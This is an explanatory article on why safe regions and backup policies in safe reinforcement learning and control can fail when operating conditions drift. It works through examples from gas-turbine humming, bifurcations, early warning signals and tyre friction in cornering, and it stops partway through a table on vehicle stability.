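# Why safe regions and backup policies can become suddenly dangerous when operating conditions change

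## What are safe regions and backup policies, and what do they assume?

A safe region is the set of states from which a machine can go on avoiding harm indefinitely. A backup policy is a fixed way of acting that keeps the machine in that region, or returns it there, when the main controller has become unreliable. Engineers combine the two to protect robots, vehicles and industrial plants whose controllers learn from experience. Both depend on operating conditions, meaning everything outside the machine's control that determines the effects of its actions, such as friction, traffic, wear and which parts still work. If these conditions change, the region and policy may no longer prevent accidents, and they can fail at the same time because they depend on the same conditions.

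Much of the work on this problem comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes a state (a position and a speed, say), takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states, and the agent tries to find the policy that earns the most reward over time. The standard model is the Markov decision process. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) defines it with four items: the states, the actions, the probability p(s′|s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and the reward r(s, a).

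An agent has to try an action to learn what it does, and a common method is to act at random some of the time. García and Fernández (2014) point out in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* that this method may crash a helicopter repeatedly. An agent without prior knowledge must enter a damaging state before it can label that state as damaging. On real hardware, even trials that end well cause wear. Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues (2016), who worked on a search-and-rescue rover, warn in *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints* that trials can endanger a robot and wear it out quickly.

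The usual theory of exploration assumes ergodicity, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) informally describes this as assuming that every mistake can eventually be forgiven. The assumption fails for a helicopter that can crash, because no policy can undo the crash. *Safe Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Pecka's thesis proposal, 2016) adds that common algorithms assume either ergodicity or that someone can restart the environment, sometimes without stating it. Safe exploration is the attempt to explore unfamiliar states and actions without causing unacceptable harm, even when some mistakes are irreversible.

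### Safe, critical and supercritical states

*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) defines safety terms with industrial plants in mind. To represent damage, it calls a transition from one state to the next fatal if its reward falls below a chosen threshold. A state is supercritical if no policy starting there can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition. A state is critical if it is not supercritical but has at least one action that can be fatal or lead to a supercritical state. All other states are safe.

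To illustrate these definitions, suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 20 metres per second and cannot swerve. Each second, it can either hold its speed or brake fully. On a dry road, full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. At 60 metres from the wall, the car is in a safe state, because another second without braking still leaves 40 metres. At 40 metres, the state is critical, because another second without braking leaves only 20 metres, which is too little to stop. At 20 metres, the state is supercritical, because no action can prevent the crash, even though the car is still undamaged.

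The safe region contains both safe and critical states, because from either kind some policy avoids harm indefinitely. States outside the region can still look safe. In a simple gas turbine simulation used by Hans and colleagues, many states looked safe by their current reward but led inevitably to damage. Similarly, as Derajić (2026) observes in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a mobile robot some distance from an obstacle may already be unable to avoid it because of the robot's speed or orientation, or the obstacle's motion. A monitor that checks only present damage or distance can therefore indicate safety when an accident has become unavoidable.

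Hans and colleagues therefore want a check before each action, and they build it from two components. One is the backup policy. From every critical state it has to reach a safe state in a finite number of non-fatal steps, and inside safe states it may take only safe actions, meaning those that cannot lead even to a critical state. Many plants already have a basic controller that ran them before any learning began, and if that controller acts safely it can do the job. Otherwise the agent has to learn a backup policy from data, and ordinary reinforcement learning is the wrong tool, since it maximises a sum in which large gains can outweigh one disaster. Hans and colleagues replace the sum with a minimum:

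Q_min(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ R(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q_min(s′, a′) ]

Here R(s, a, s′) is the reward for the transition. The value of an action becomes the worst single reward that can follow it if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards.

The other component is the safety function, which estimates the lowest reward the agent would receive if it took a proposed action and then switched to the backup policy. The agent learns this estimate from records of earlier states, actions and lowest rewards. Hans and colleagues consider safe exploration essentially solved once both components are in place, provided that safe policies exist for the process and exploration begins in a safe state.

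Moldovan and Abbeel object that the method relies on a best estimate of how the system behaves and ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. The objection is reasonable, because a backup policy that works in the most likely model of the plant may fail in a slightly less likely one, and nothing in the estimate would show this.

### Getting back, falling back and staying inside

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to return. They describe a novice pilot who keeps a model helicopter low enough to land safely if the motor is shut off, and a skier who avoids a valley with no lift out. Formally, the agent starts from a home state, and someone may recall it at an unknown time. Its outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy that reaches home with probability at least δ from wherever the agent is when recalled.

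In one of their simulated landscapes, an explorer could move east into promising ground, but its way back crossed a square of unknown height, and one of the five possible heights would have blocked it. The move was therefore safe with probability 0.8. An explorer with δ, the required probability of safety, set to 1 stayed where it was. Explorers went east only when δ was 0.6 or lower, because the exact calculation is intractable in general and the approximation used instead doubled the estimated chance of failure from 0.2 to 0.4.

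The two authors also argue that safety is a property of policies, not states. In one of their counterexamples, a safe policy and an unsafe policy pass through the same state and take the same action there, but they differ in what the agent does next and how often. Safe regions are still useful, but a state's membership in one means only that some policy avoids harm from that state. This doesn't help an agent whose backup policy is a different one.

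García and Fernández's agent begins with a baseline behaviour, a controller that can demonstrate the task safely but performs far from optimally. The agent stores the states it has met and counts a new state as known if it lies within a set distance of a stored one. In known states, the agent tries small variations on what it has learned. In an unknown state, the baseline behaviour takes over until the agent returns to a known one. A fallback is such a handover and the manoeuvre it produces. García and Fernández concede that the baseline cannot supply the right action everywhere. They require only that it lower the chance of damage and do better than random exploration, which is much weaker than the guarantee in Hans and colleagues' definition.

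Control engineers reached a similar idea in a different way, and *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) surveys their work up to that time. An invariant set is a region that the system never leaves once inside. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two types. A set is forward invariant if the system stays inside under one particular policy. It is control invariant if every state in it has at least one permitted input that keeps the system inside. If the set also lies within the limits on speed, temperature or position, a system that stays in it stays safe. Many safety filters depend on such a set. They check each proposed action and replace it if it would take the system out of the safe region.

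For a fixed process, the largest control-invariant set within the limits corresponds to the states left after removing Hans and colleagues' supercritical states. This set is often too hard to compute, so *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025), which concerns the control of orientation, uses a smaller invariant set with a known control law. The smaller set allows less freedom of movement, but it comes with a policy that demonstrably keeps the system inside it.

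### The missing half of the claim

A claim that a state is safe is incomplete unless it also specifies the operating conditions. On packed snow, full braking slows the same car by only 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 100 metres to stop from 20 metres per second.

| Distance to the wall at 20 m/s | Dry road | Packed snow |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 45 m or more | 120 m or more |
| Critical | 25 to 45 m | 100 to 120 m |
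| Supercritical | under 25 m | under 100 m |

With the same state and programming, a car 60 metres from the wall is safe on the dry road but supercritical on snow. Its safety margin, the distance from the point at which harm becomes unavoidable, is 35 metres on the dry road; on snow the car is already 40 metres past that point. The backup policy is to brake fully in both cases, but on snow the car still hits the wall at about 12.6 metres per second.

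Most of the definitions above have no term for operating conditions. Hans and colleagues use a single decision process whose transition probabilities do not vary with weather or wear. Their safety function also depends on the backup policy, because it predicts what happens if that policy takes over. If the backup policy stops working, the old records still count actions as safe based on rescues that would now fail. García and Fernández measure how far a new state is from stored states, and that distance stays at zero when the surface under a familiar position turns to ice. The agent would treat the state as known and would not use the baseline.

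Moldovan and Abbeel do account for an agent's uncertainty about its world. Their agent holds a belief, a probability distribution over possible worlds, and updates it as it learns. They show that having a way back in each possible world is not enough, because if the route differs between worlds, an agent that cannot tell which world it is in has no return policy to rely on. But each possible world is fixed, so the belief can cover a road that may turn out to be closed, but not one that was open on the way out and closes before the agent is recalled.

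The definition of an invariant set comes closest to stating the conditions under which the guarantee holds. The 2025 work on orientation control requires the system to stay inside the invariant set for every disturbance in a given set, so a reader can see which disturbances the guarantee covers. Schoellig and colleagues likewise make the safe set depend on the assumed dynamics and the admissible disturbances. The guarantee holds for a gust within the stated bounds but not for one beyond them, though the system may still survive.

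The unwritten part is generally called the stationarity assumption, which holds that the same action in the same state has the same distribution of effects at all times. An environment that breaks this assumption is nonstationary. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, Tomashevskiy (2026) writes that most existing safe reinforcement learning methods make the assumption, and that it is not always clear how far their safety constraints hold during and after a shift. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same weakness in deployment, where designers take for granted that constraints stay valid once the system is in use.

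The assumption that conditions stay the same often enters through the data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) reports that the most successful approaches learn the set of safe states from earlier recordings, and that the available demonstrations often limit these approaches. The recordings also reflect the friction, tyres and traffic on the days they were made. In theory, one remedy is to add the missing variable. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes each transition depend on the state, the action and a hidden context that varies over time. Because the context is hidden, the agent cannot directly observe which version of the safe region applies.

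### Four kinds of change

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) lists the dynamics, the rewards, the costs and the validity of the safety constraint itself as operating conditions that can change. Sorting changes by how they arrive and what they affect is more useful for keeping a machine safe.

Drift is gradual change. Coursey and colleagues give the example of a rover whose components slowly degrade during a long Mars mission. Some drift has outside causes, and some comes from the agent itself, as its trials wear out the machine. Keeping to familiar states may not protect a cautious agent forever, because, as Tomashevskiy notes, slow change can eventually affect all of the data, which would leave no familiar states.

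The car faces an abrupt change in surroundings when it drives from dry asphalt onto packed snow. Coursey and colleagues simulated an abrupt change of task instead. A robot arm learned to turn off a faucet and then had to push a button, and in both tasks it was supposed to avoid tipping a coffee mug that stood in the way. With one established method, which builds a limit on harm into training, violations spiked when the task switched and again when the button task returned. The rule about the mug stayed the same, but the goal changed along with the scene, and the researchers attributed the spikes partly to forgetting, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of new surroundings.

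Component failure takes away part of what the agent can do or perceive. In another of the group's simulations, a two-legged runner had to stay below about 3.2 metres per second while the researchers removed and restored its front or back leg every million time steps. Commands the agent sent to the missing joints had no effect. This kind of failure directly threatens a backup policy, which is a list of commands that someone once found to work. A control-invariant set is also vulnerable because it requires a suitable input in every state, and the failure may have removed that input.

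What counts as safe can also change even when the machine and the ground do not. Tomashevskiy imagines an autonomous car limited to 40 miles per hour to suit its test environment. That limit can be dangerous on a highway where other traffic moves faster, and off the road 40 may be far too fast. In Hans and colleagues' terms, the set of fatal states has changed, so the critical and supercritical states change too. A car that tracks how it responds to its brakes has some chance of noticing snow, but not a change in the posted speed limit, which doesn't affect braking response.

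## How can a gradual change make a safe region dangerous all at once?

Drift can eliminate every state that a backup policy could keep safe, even though it seems the mildest of these changes because the plant behaves almost the same from one day to the next. BurnSim, the simulated gas turbine on which Hans and colleagues tested their method, is simple enough to show this with a pocket calculator.

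### A gas turbine with one drifting number

In a gas turbine's combustion chamber, uneven burning makes sound waves, which can disturb the burning further. Bonciolini, Ebi and colleagues (2018), in *Experiments and modelling of rate-dependent transition delay in a stochastic subcritical bifurcation*, recall that the engines of the Saturn V moon rocket needed 2,000 full-scale tests because of this effect. Engineers have many names for it, including "humming", which is listed in *Combustion Thermoacoustics* (2022), a set of slides from the jet-engine research society ISABE.

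BurnSim reduces the turbine to two numbers, fuel f (from 0 to just under 1) and humming h. At each step the controller lowers the fuel by 0.05, keeps it or raises it by 0.05. The new humming is then

h_new = max(2 × f_new × h, f_new / 5)

The first term makes humming feed on itself. At a fuel level of 0.50 it holds steady, above that it grows, and below that it fades. The second term is a floor, the humming that a flame of that size produces anyway. The reward is

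r = 4 × f_new² − ((h_new − f_new / 5) / 5)²

More fuel raises the reward, humming above the floor lowers it, and a reward below −1 is fatal. The fatal humming level is therefore about 6.82 when fuel is 0.45 and 6.48 when it is 0.40.

The prespecified backup policy depends only on fuel. It raises fuel when it is at or below 0.40 and lowers it otherwise, so fuel eventually alternates between 0.40 and 0.45. The step up multiplies humming by 0.9 and the step down multiplies it by 0.8. Each pair of steps therefore cuts humming to 72 percent of its previous value, until humming reaches the floor and alternates between 0.09 and 0.08.

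Hans and colleagues keep the factor 2 fixed. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, replaces the 2 with a number g that gradually increases, as it might if wear changed how strongly the chamber amplifies sound. A pair of steps then multiplies humming by 0.40g × 0.45g, or 0.18g², which reaches 1 when g is about 2.357.

| g | Two-step multiplier | Steps for humming of 1 to settle back | Steps from rest to a fatal reward |
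|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.720 | 16 | never |
| 2.20 | 0.871 | 36 | never |
| 2.30 | 0.952 | 100 | never |
| 2.35 | 0.994 | 808 | never |
| 2.36 | 1.003 | never | about 3,430 |
| 2.40 | 1.037 | never | 240 |
| 2.50 | 1.125 | never | 74 |

All rows start at fuel 0.45, and the last column starts from the resting level of 0.09. At this fuel setting, if g is below 2.357, the backup can bring the turbine back from any humming level that has not already done damage. Above 2.357, it cannot protect the turbine even from the quietest start. As g crosses this value, the set of states that the backup makes safe at this fuel setting goes from all those where damage has not already occurred to none, without shrinking first.

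The full safe region, which contains every state that at least one policy can keep safe, hardly changes. At g = 2.4, a controller that cut fuel at every step could still rescue the turbine from humming of up to 6.75 at fuel 0.45. Holding fuel at 0.40 would also work from the resting state, since each step would multiply humming by 0.96. The resting state is therefore still safe, even though the backup policy would eventually wreck the turbine from there.

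### When a resting state disappears

Mathematicians call such an event a bifurcation. A resting state appears, vanishes or loses its stability as some parameter passes a threshold. BurnSim's resting pattern under the backup is the alternation between two low humming levels. It vanishes above the threshold because the floor always leaves some humming, which the backup now amplifies. Climate and ecosystem researchers speak of tipping points, which *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) describes as abrupt and sometimes irreversible changes in response to only a gradual change in conditions.

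The textbook case is the saddle-node bifurcation. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, write it in its simplest form, which without random disturbances is

dx/dt = −(x² + λ)

Here x is the state and λ is a condition that slowly rises. While λ is negative, there are two resting states. The one at x = √|λ| is stable, so x returns to it after a small push. The other, at x = −√|λ|, is unstable and marks the edge of the safe region, because x never returns if pushed below it. As λ rises to zero, the two states approach each other, merge and disappear. After that, x runs away no matter where it starts.

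The gap between the two states is 2√|λ|, so a steady drift in λ closes it faster near the threshold at λ = 0. If λ starts at −1, the gap is 2. Half of that gap remains three quarters of the way to the threshold, and a tenth remains after 99 percent of the way. The last one percent of the drift removes that tenth. An engineer who extended the early trend in a straight line would expect the threshold to be much further off than it is.

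*System Identification near a Hopf Bifurcation via the Noise-Induced Dynamics* (2021) explains that oscillations in real combustors often arise through a Hopf bifurcation, in which a steady state gives way to a repeating cycle. In the supercritical version, the cycle exists only beyond the threshold. In the subcritical version, there is also a range of conditions before the threshold where the steady state and the cycle are both stable. When the steady state then loses its stability at the threshold, the combustor jumps to a large oscillation.

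Bonciolini and colleagues saw the consequences in a laboratory burner. They raised and lowered the fuel-air ratio 100 times, taking four seconds for each ramp. Within the range where both states are stable, the burner tended to stay quiet as the ratio rose and loud as it fell. Returning the ratio to a value at which the burner had been quiet therefore did not promptly quiet it. A backup policy that undoes the last change in settings would run into this problem.

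Some bifurcations involve no jump. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, analysed three models of honeybee colonies in which the death rate of foraging bees slowly rises. The size of a healthy colony falls continuously and reaches zero at the critical death rate, in a transcritical bifurcation. If the death rate rose slowly, the colony would be nearly empty before the rate reached that critical value.

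### How the largest safe region can vanish

Bifurcations are defined for systems that follow a given rule of behaviour. For a machine that can choose its actions, the corresponding object is the largest safe region, which mathematicians call the viability kernel. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) credits the term to Jean-Pierre Aubin.

*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018), a paper on walking and running robots, gives a procedure for computing the safe region on a grid of states. It starts with every state-action pair that avoids immediate failure, then repeatedly removes pairs that lead to a state with no remaining actions, until there are none left to remove. Some states survive the first pass but are removed in a later one, because all their remaining actions lead to states that have since been removed.

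Because of this repeated trimming, a small change in conditions can have a large effect on the kernel. A state stays in the kernel only if the system can move from it to a state that is also in the kernel. If a slight change removes one state, the states that depended on it may be removed too, followed by the states that depended on those.

Das and Yorke (2015) worked out an example in *Avoiding extremes using Partial Control*. Their toy economy has a growth rate x between 0 and 1, and a value below 0.5 counts as a crash. Each year the growth rate becomes 1.3x if x is at most 0.7, and 0.91 − 3(x − 0.7) otherwise, so very fast growth leads to a slump. A disturbance of up to 0.05 then hits the economy, and the government sees it and applies a correction of limited size. The largest correction is smaller than the largest disturbance, so the government cannot always cancel the disturbance.

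With corrections of up to 0.04, the largest safe set consists of three separate intervals, roughly 0.575 to 0.614, 0.737 to 0.754 and 0.802 to 0.808. From either of the lower two, the next year's value before correction can fall anywhere between 0.697 and 0.848, and the government needs both upper intervals to be able to bring every value in that range back into the set. From the top interval, the economy lands near the bottom one, so no interval is safe without the other two.

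If the government's maximum correction weakens slowly, as an ageing motor might, the safe set abruptly changes from two intervals to three near 0.045. The endpoints then move smoothly until the maximum correction reaches about 0.0357, where one interval shrinks to a single point. Below that value, the entire safe set disappears. Das and Yorke's equations for the endpoints imply that just before it disappears, the set still has about two thirds of the total length it had at 0.04, so someone tracking only that length would see a moderate decline and then a sudden drop to zero.

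The paper also proves that the safe set changes continuously, without such breaks, unless one of its intervals has shrunk to a point or the gap between two neighbouring intervals is exactly twice the maximum correction. The theorem covers only one-dimensional systems that stretch small differences at every step, so it doesn't establish how often safe regions break up in robots or power plants. It does show that a gradual change can cause an abrupt loss of safe states, even when the controller always makes the best choice available.

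The effects of such a loss vary more. For a system that evolves without a controller inside a closed and bounded set, *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* gives a theorem that either the viability kernel is nonempty or every path leaves the set within a finite time bound that is the same for all starting points. That bound can be long. In the saddle-node equation just past the threshold, x takes at most π/√λ to run away from any start, which is about 31 time units for λ = 0.01 and 314 for λ = 0.0001. A system can therefore keep looking normal for a long time after losing its whole safe region.

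### Three things "sudden" can mean

People describe all of these cases as sudden danger, but they use the word for different things, and each calls for a different defence.

Sometimes conditions change abruptly, as when a car crosses from asphalt onto packed snow or a valve sticks. The safe region changes as a result, and no threshold effect is needed to explain it. The defence is to sense the new condition quickly or to have left enough margin for it beforehand.

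Sometimes a smooth change in conditions causes a sudden jump in the outcome. Pavithran and Sujith (2021) demonstrated this in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, using a Rijke tube, a metre-long duct with air flowing through it and an electrically heated wire mesh inside. They raised the heater power in small stages and let the air settle after each. Pressure fluctuations stayed near the noise level of about 5 pascals until the power reached roughly 600 watts, when large, sustained oscillations began. No setting produced milder oscillations that an operator could have learned from.

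Sometimes the only abrupt change is in whether the backup counts as safe. "Safe forever" is a yes-or-no property, and BurnSim's backup loses it when a smoothly changing multiplier passes 1, but little else changes at that point. At g = 2.36, the turbine would run for more than 3,000 steps before a fatal reward. If the backup only had to stay safe for the next 1,000 steps, it would pass until g reached about 2.367. Even at g = 2.4, humming is only about 0.79 halfway to the fatal reward, less than an eighth of the fatal level.

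This last kind of suddenness is more than a matter of definition, because a safety filter has to allow or block each action and so constantly turns smooth quantities into yes-or-no decisions. In BurnSim, even a gradual build-up doesn't make the backup policy safe to use. An alarm set at twice the normal humming would go off at step 40 when g is 2.4, leaving 200 steps to act. But handing over to the backup policy wouldn't help, because the backup is what makes the humming grow. The extra time is useful only if there is a different response, such as holding the fuel at 0.40.

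The three can also combine. A gradual change may push a verdict past its threshold without anyone noticing, and a modest, sudden change in conditions may then cause a large jump in the outcome.

### Does a shrinking margin give warning?

If a safety margin shrinks a little each day, a careful operator should notice and stop in time, provided the margin is visible in what the operator measures. In BurnSim it isn't. At fuel 0.45, the resting humming is exactly 0.09 for every g up to 2.357, and the distance between it and its fatal level stays at 6.73 the whole time. At fuel 0.40, the resting humming rises from 0.080 to 0.085, which an ordinary sensor might well miss.

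The turbine recovers more slowly as g increases. After a disturbance that pushes humming up to 1, it needs 16 steps to settle when g is 2 and 808 when g is 2.35. Researchers call this critical slowing down, and it occurs near many kinds of bifurcation. In the saddle-node equation, x returns to rest at a rate of 2√|λ|, which falls to zero at the threshold.

If a system is noisy, slower recovery can be seen without disturbing the system on purpose. As Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen explain, small random pushes continually move it away from its resting state. When recovery is slow, the effect of each push lasts longer, so consecutive readings are more alike and the effects of successive pushes accumulate. The lag-1 autocorrelation, which measures how closely each reading predicts the next, should therefore rise, and so should the variance. BurnSim has no noise, so its undisturbed readings would show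 neither increase.

When Pavithran and Sujith continuously raised the heater voltage in a Rijke tube, autocorrelation climbed from near zero well before the oscillations began, while variance rose only at about the moment they started. An operator would therefore have had some warning from the growing regularity of the faint noise, but almost none from how loud the duct was.

Faster drift left less warning time, according to *Early warnings are too late when parameters change rapidly* (Radhakrishnan, Pavithran and colleagues, 2025). The warning time fell roughly as the rate of change to the power −0.76, so a ramp ten times faster left about a sixth of the time. Faster ramps also carried the tube further past its threshold before oscillations began. At 120 millivolts per second, they began about 470 watts beyond the 600-watt mark.

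BurnSim behaves the same way. If g starts at 2 and rises by 0.001 per step, the first fatal reward comes about 144 steps after g passes the threshold, when g is 2.50. If g rises ten times as fast, the first fatal reward comes only 46 steps after the threshold, but g has already reached 2.82. The faster rise therefore gives the system less time before the first fatal reward and leaves g further past the threshold when it comes.

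This delay weakens any fallback that waits for a dangerous reading before acting. Bonciolini and colleagues note that gas turbines and aircraft engines have controllers that monitor pressure in the combustion chamber and change the settings, or cut off the fuel, when it gets too high. They simulated such a controller at two speeds of drift, one five times as fast as the other. The controller restored quiet in both cases, but with the faster drift the oscillation stayed above the danger level for twice as long on average and released nine times as much energy. The machine might therefore have suffered damage before the controller restored quiet.

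A warning signal can also respond to a mild change and then miss a larger one. In *Early warning signals for primary and secondary bifurcation to oscillatory instabilities*, Radhakrishnan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a ring-shaped combustor with sixteen burners. As they enriched the fuel mixture, it first went from noise to mild oscillation, at pressures of around 100 pascals, and later jumped to oscillations about five times as large. Autocorrelation rose before the mild oscillation and then stayed close to its maximum of 1, so it could not rise enough to signal the jump. Its steadiness therefore did not mean that the safety margin was steady. To warn of both transitions, the researchers propose a measure with adjustable sensitivity, based on the frequency content of the sound.

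Early warning signals have a mixed record outside the laboratory. Dakos and colleagues reviewed applications across climate science, ecology and human systems, and in most of the case studies the signals performed well at detecting tipping points. But success with known tipping points doesn't show how often the signals give false alarms, and measuring that requires comparable systems that didn't tip.

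Proverbio and colleagues analysed temperatures from ten beehives in northern Italy, five of which were infested with mites and eventually collapsed. They scored how well each indicator separated the collapsing hives from the survivors, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The slowing signals, variance and autocorrelation, scored 0.32 and 0.48 with daily averages, and 0.53 and 0.38 with readings every 20 minutes. A fall in mean temperature was the best indicator, at 0.66. With only ten hives, none of these figures is precise, but the slowing signals evidently rose in many healthy colonies too.

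Their simulations suggest that scarce data was part of the reason. Even in a model known to have a bifurcation, a year of readings gave no lasting, statistically significant signal. In much longer simulated records, the signal became significant only after about 1,600 days. In the real hives, temperature also followed colony strength only loosely, and its random fluctuations were strongly correlated over time, which can hide or imitate slowing.

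Whether a warning appears also depends on where the sensor sits. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that if a reading mixes the weakening part of a system with a stable but noisy part, the noise can mask the warning signal until the system is very near the threshold. They conclude that the absence of a warning is not evidence that the system is far from danger. False alarms are also possible. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) points out that the usual statistics can mimic slowing when no tipping point is near.

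Even a correct measurement of slowing may not show an operator how close the system is to escaping. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) separates that closeness from how slowly the system recovers. In the case it describes, both measures worsened together, as recovery time roughly doubled and the distance to the edge halved. But in BurnSim, recovery under the backup becomes fifty times slower while the distance to the fatal level at fuel 0.45 doesn't change.

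All these methods also rely on the drift being slow and fairly regular. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) study how warnings lose skill when the change speeds up or the system responds nonlinearly, because extending the past trend no longer predicts the future. The problem is worse for step-like shocks and for transitions triggered by noise or by the speed of the change, which Proverbio and colleagues list among the abrupt changes for which theory predicts no slowing.

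Recovery speed depends on both the plant and the policy running it, so readings taken under the main policy don't show how slowly the plant would recover under the backup. This problem follows from BurnSim's arithmetic and isn't relevant to studies of hives and combustors. Suppose the main policy holds fuel at 0.35 while g drifts to 2.35. Humming of 1 then settles in 14 steps, and the readings look healthy. Under the backup, the same disturbance would take 808 steps to settle.

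## Why can the same steering action be safe one moment and cause a crash the next?

A car going round a bend at a steady speed is still accelerating, because its direction keeps changing. On a bend of radius R at speed v, it needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R, which has to come from friction between the tyres and the road. Friction can supply at most about μg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the friction coefficient, the largest horizontal force the tyres can exert divided by the load pressing them onto the road.

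At 20 m/s on a bend with a radius of 80 metres, a car needs 5.0 m/s² of lateral acceleration. Dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient (μ) of about 0.8, can supply 7.8 m/s², so the car holds the bend easily. At μ = 0.52 the road can supply 5.1 m/s², which leaves almost no margin. At μ = 0.50 it can supply only 4.9 m/s², and the car runs wide even though the steering action is the same.

Ordinary weather can lower a road's friction below the threshold of about 0.51. *Traction Adaptive Motion Planning and Control at The Limits of Handling* (Svensson, Bujarbaruah and colleagues, 2020) uses friction values of 0.8 for a dry road, 0.5 for a wet one and 0.3 for snow. In its opening example, a vehicle takes a curve comfortably at 15 m/s on a dry road but slides into the opposing lane on a wet one. *muSync-GS* (2026), a paper on generating driving videos of bad weather, cites measured ranges of 0.8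 to 1.0 for dry roads and 0.20 to 0.25 for new snow.

The car cannot easily sense this margin. While it holds the bend, its accelerometer reads 5.0 m/s² whether the road could have supplied 7.8 or 5.1. Ojala (2026) explains in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* that the available friction can generally be observed only at the limits of grip. Ojala simulated a drive with deliberately harsh braking and steering, and tested several methods that estimate friction during the drive. Their average errors ranged from 0.10 to 0.29, so even the smallest was about five times the difference between 0.52 and 0.50. A new method that analyses the recording after the drive cut the error to 0.05. Ojala expects worse results from ordinary driving, in which tyres seldom reach their limit.

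### Braking uses the same grip

Braking, the obvious fallback, becomes less effective as friction falls, as in the earlier example of the car heading for the wall. The ideal braking distance is v²/(2μg), so stopping from 20 m/s takes 25 metres on a dry road, 41 metres at μ = 0.5 and 136 metres at μ = 0.15.

In a bend there is a further problem, because braking and steering compete for the same grip. Svensson and colleagues express the limit for a single tyre as

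√(F_x² + F_y²) ≤ μF_z

where F_x is the force along the direction of travel, F_y is the sideways force and F_z is the load on the tyre. Engineers call this limit the friction circle. A tyre that uses all its grip for braking has none left for turning.

Suppose the backup policy is to follow the lane while braking at 3 m/s². In the 80-metre bend, cornering alone takes 5 m/s², so braking there raises the total acceleration to √(5² + 3²) = 5.8 m/s², which requires μ to be at least 0.59. If μ is between 0.51 and 0.59, the car can hold the bend at constant speed but skids if the backup policy brakes.

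A gentler backup policy would brake using only the grip not needed for cornering. As the car slows, cornering takes less grip, so the car can brake harder. The stopping distance along the bend is then (R/2) × arcsin(v²/(μgR)).

| μ | Spare sideways grip in the bend | Stopping distance on a straight road | Stopping distance along the bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.8 m/s² | 25 m | 28 m |
| 0.52 | 0.1 m/s² | 39 m | 55 m |
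| 0.50 | none | 41 m | car runs wide |
| 0.15 | none | 136 m | car runs wide |

When the friction coefficient μ falls from 0.80 to 0.52, the stopping distance grows by about half on a straight road but doubles in the bend. If a car in the bend used all its grip to brake in a straight line at μ = 0.50, it would stop almost 10 metres outside its intended path.

Svensson and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong friction value on an 8.5-tonne Volvo truck. The truck approached a turn at 8 m/s, and the friction coefficient dropped from 0.8 to 0.2 just before it. A motion planner that still assumed 0.8 planned for more force than the tyres could provide, and the truck left its lane at 7 m/s and came to rest 15 metres outside it. With the true value, the planner slowed the truck to 5.5 m/s before the turn and kept it in the lane. The researchers had measured the friction in advance, so the test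 shows the benefit of knowing it but not how a vehicle would find it out.

A planner that always assumes the road is slippery can also crash. On a dry surface, a truck was travelling at 15 m/s when an obstacle representing a pedestrian appeared 15 metres ahead. A planner that assumed μ = 0.4 hit the obstacle at 13.9 m/s, while one that used the true value of 0.8 steered around it. In 40 harder trials at 10 m/s, with obstacles appearing 11 to 13 metres ahead, the planner that assumed 0.8 avoided 11 obstacles, the one that assumed 0.6 avoided 6, and the one that assumed 0.4 avoided 4.

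### When a steady turn disappears

The limit μg represents grip as a fixed ceiling, but a real tyre approaches its limit gradually. *On the handling of automated vehicles* (Oh, Avedisov and Orosz, 2021) describes how a cornering tyre deforms, so that the wheel travels at a slight angle to the direction it points in. As this slip angle grows, the sideways force rises to a peak and then falls to a lower level, where the whole contact area slides.

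What happens next depends on which tyres pass their peak first. *Dual-Envelope Constrained Nonlinear MPC for Distributed Drive Electric Vehicles Drifting* (Gan, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyses the combinations in a simplified car model. If only the front tyres are past their peak, the car can remain stable, though it runs wide. If only the rear tyres are, the turn is unstable, and a small disturbance in the wrong direction grows into a spin.

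At a given speed and steering angle, a car can have both a stable and an unstable cornering state. In Gan and colleagues' model, the stable state moves towards the unstable one as the steering angle grows. If uneven torque at the wheels twists the car further into the turn, the two states eventually merge. This merger is the saddle-node bifurcation from the gas-turbine discussion, and beyond it the car has no nearby steady turn to settle into.

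In *Elucidating Vehicle Lateral Dynamics Using a Bifurcation Analysis*, Liaw, Chiang and Lee (2007) used CarSim, a commercial vehicle simulator, to show how narrow the boundary can be. They held the speed and steering angle fixed during each run.

| Speed | Front-wheel angle at which the car settled | Front-wheel angle at which it became unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 72 km/h (20 m/s) | 9.09° | 9.14° |
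| 108 km/h (30 m/s) | 4.89° | 4.93° |
| 144 km/h (40 m/s) | 2.91° | 2.94° |

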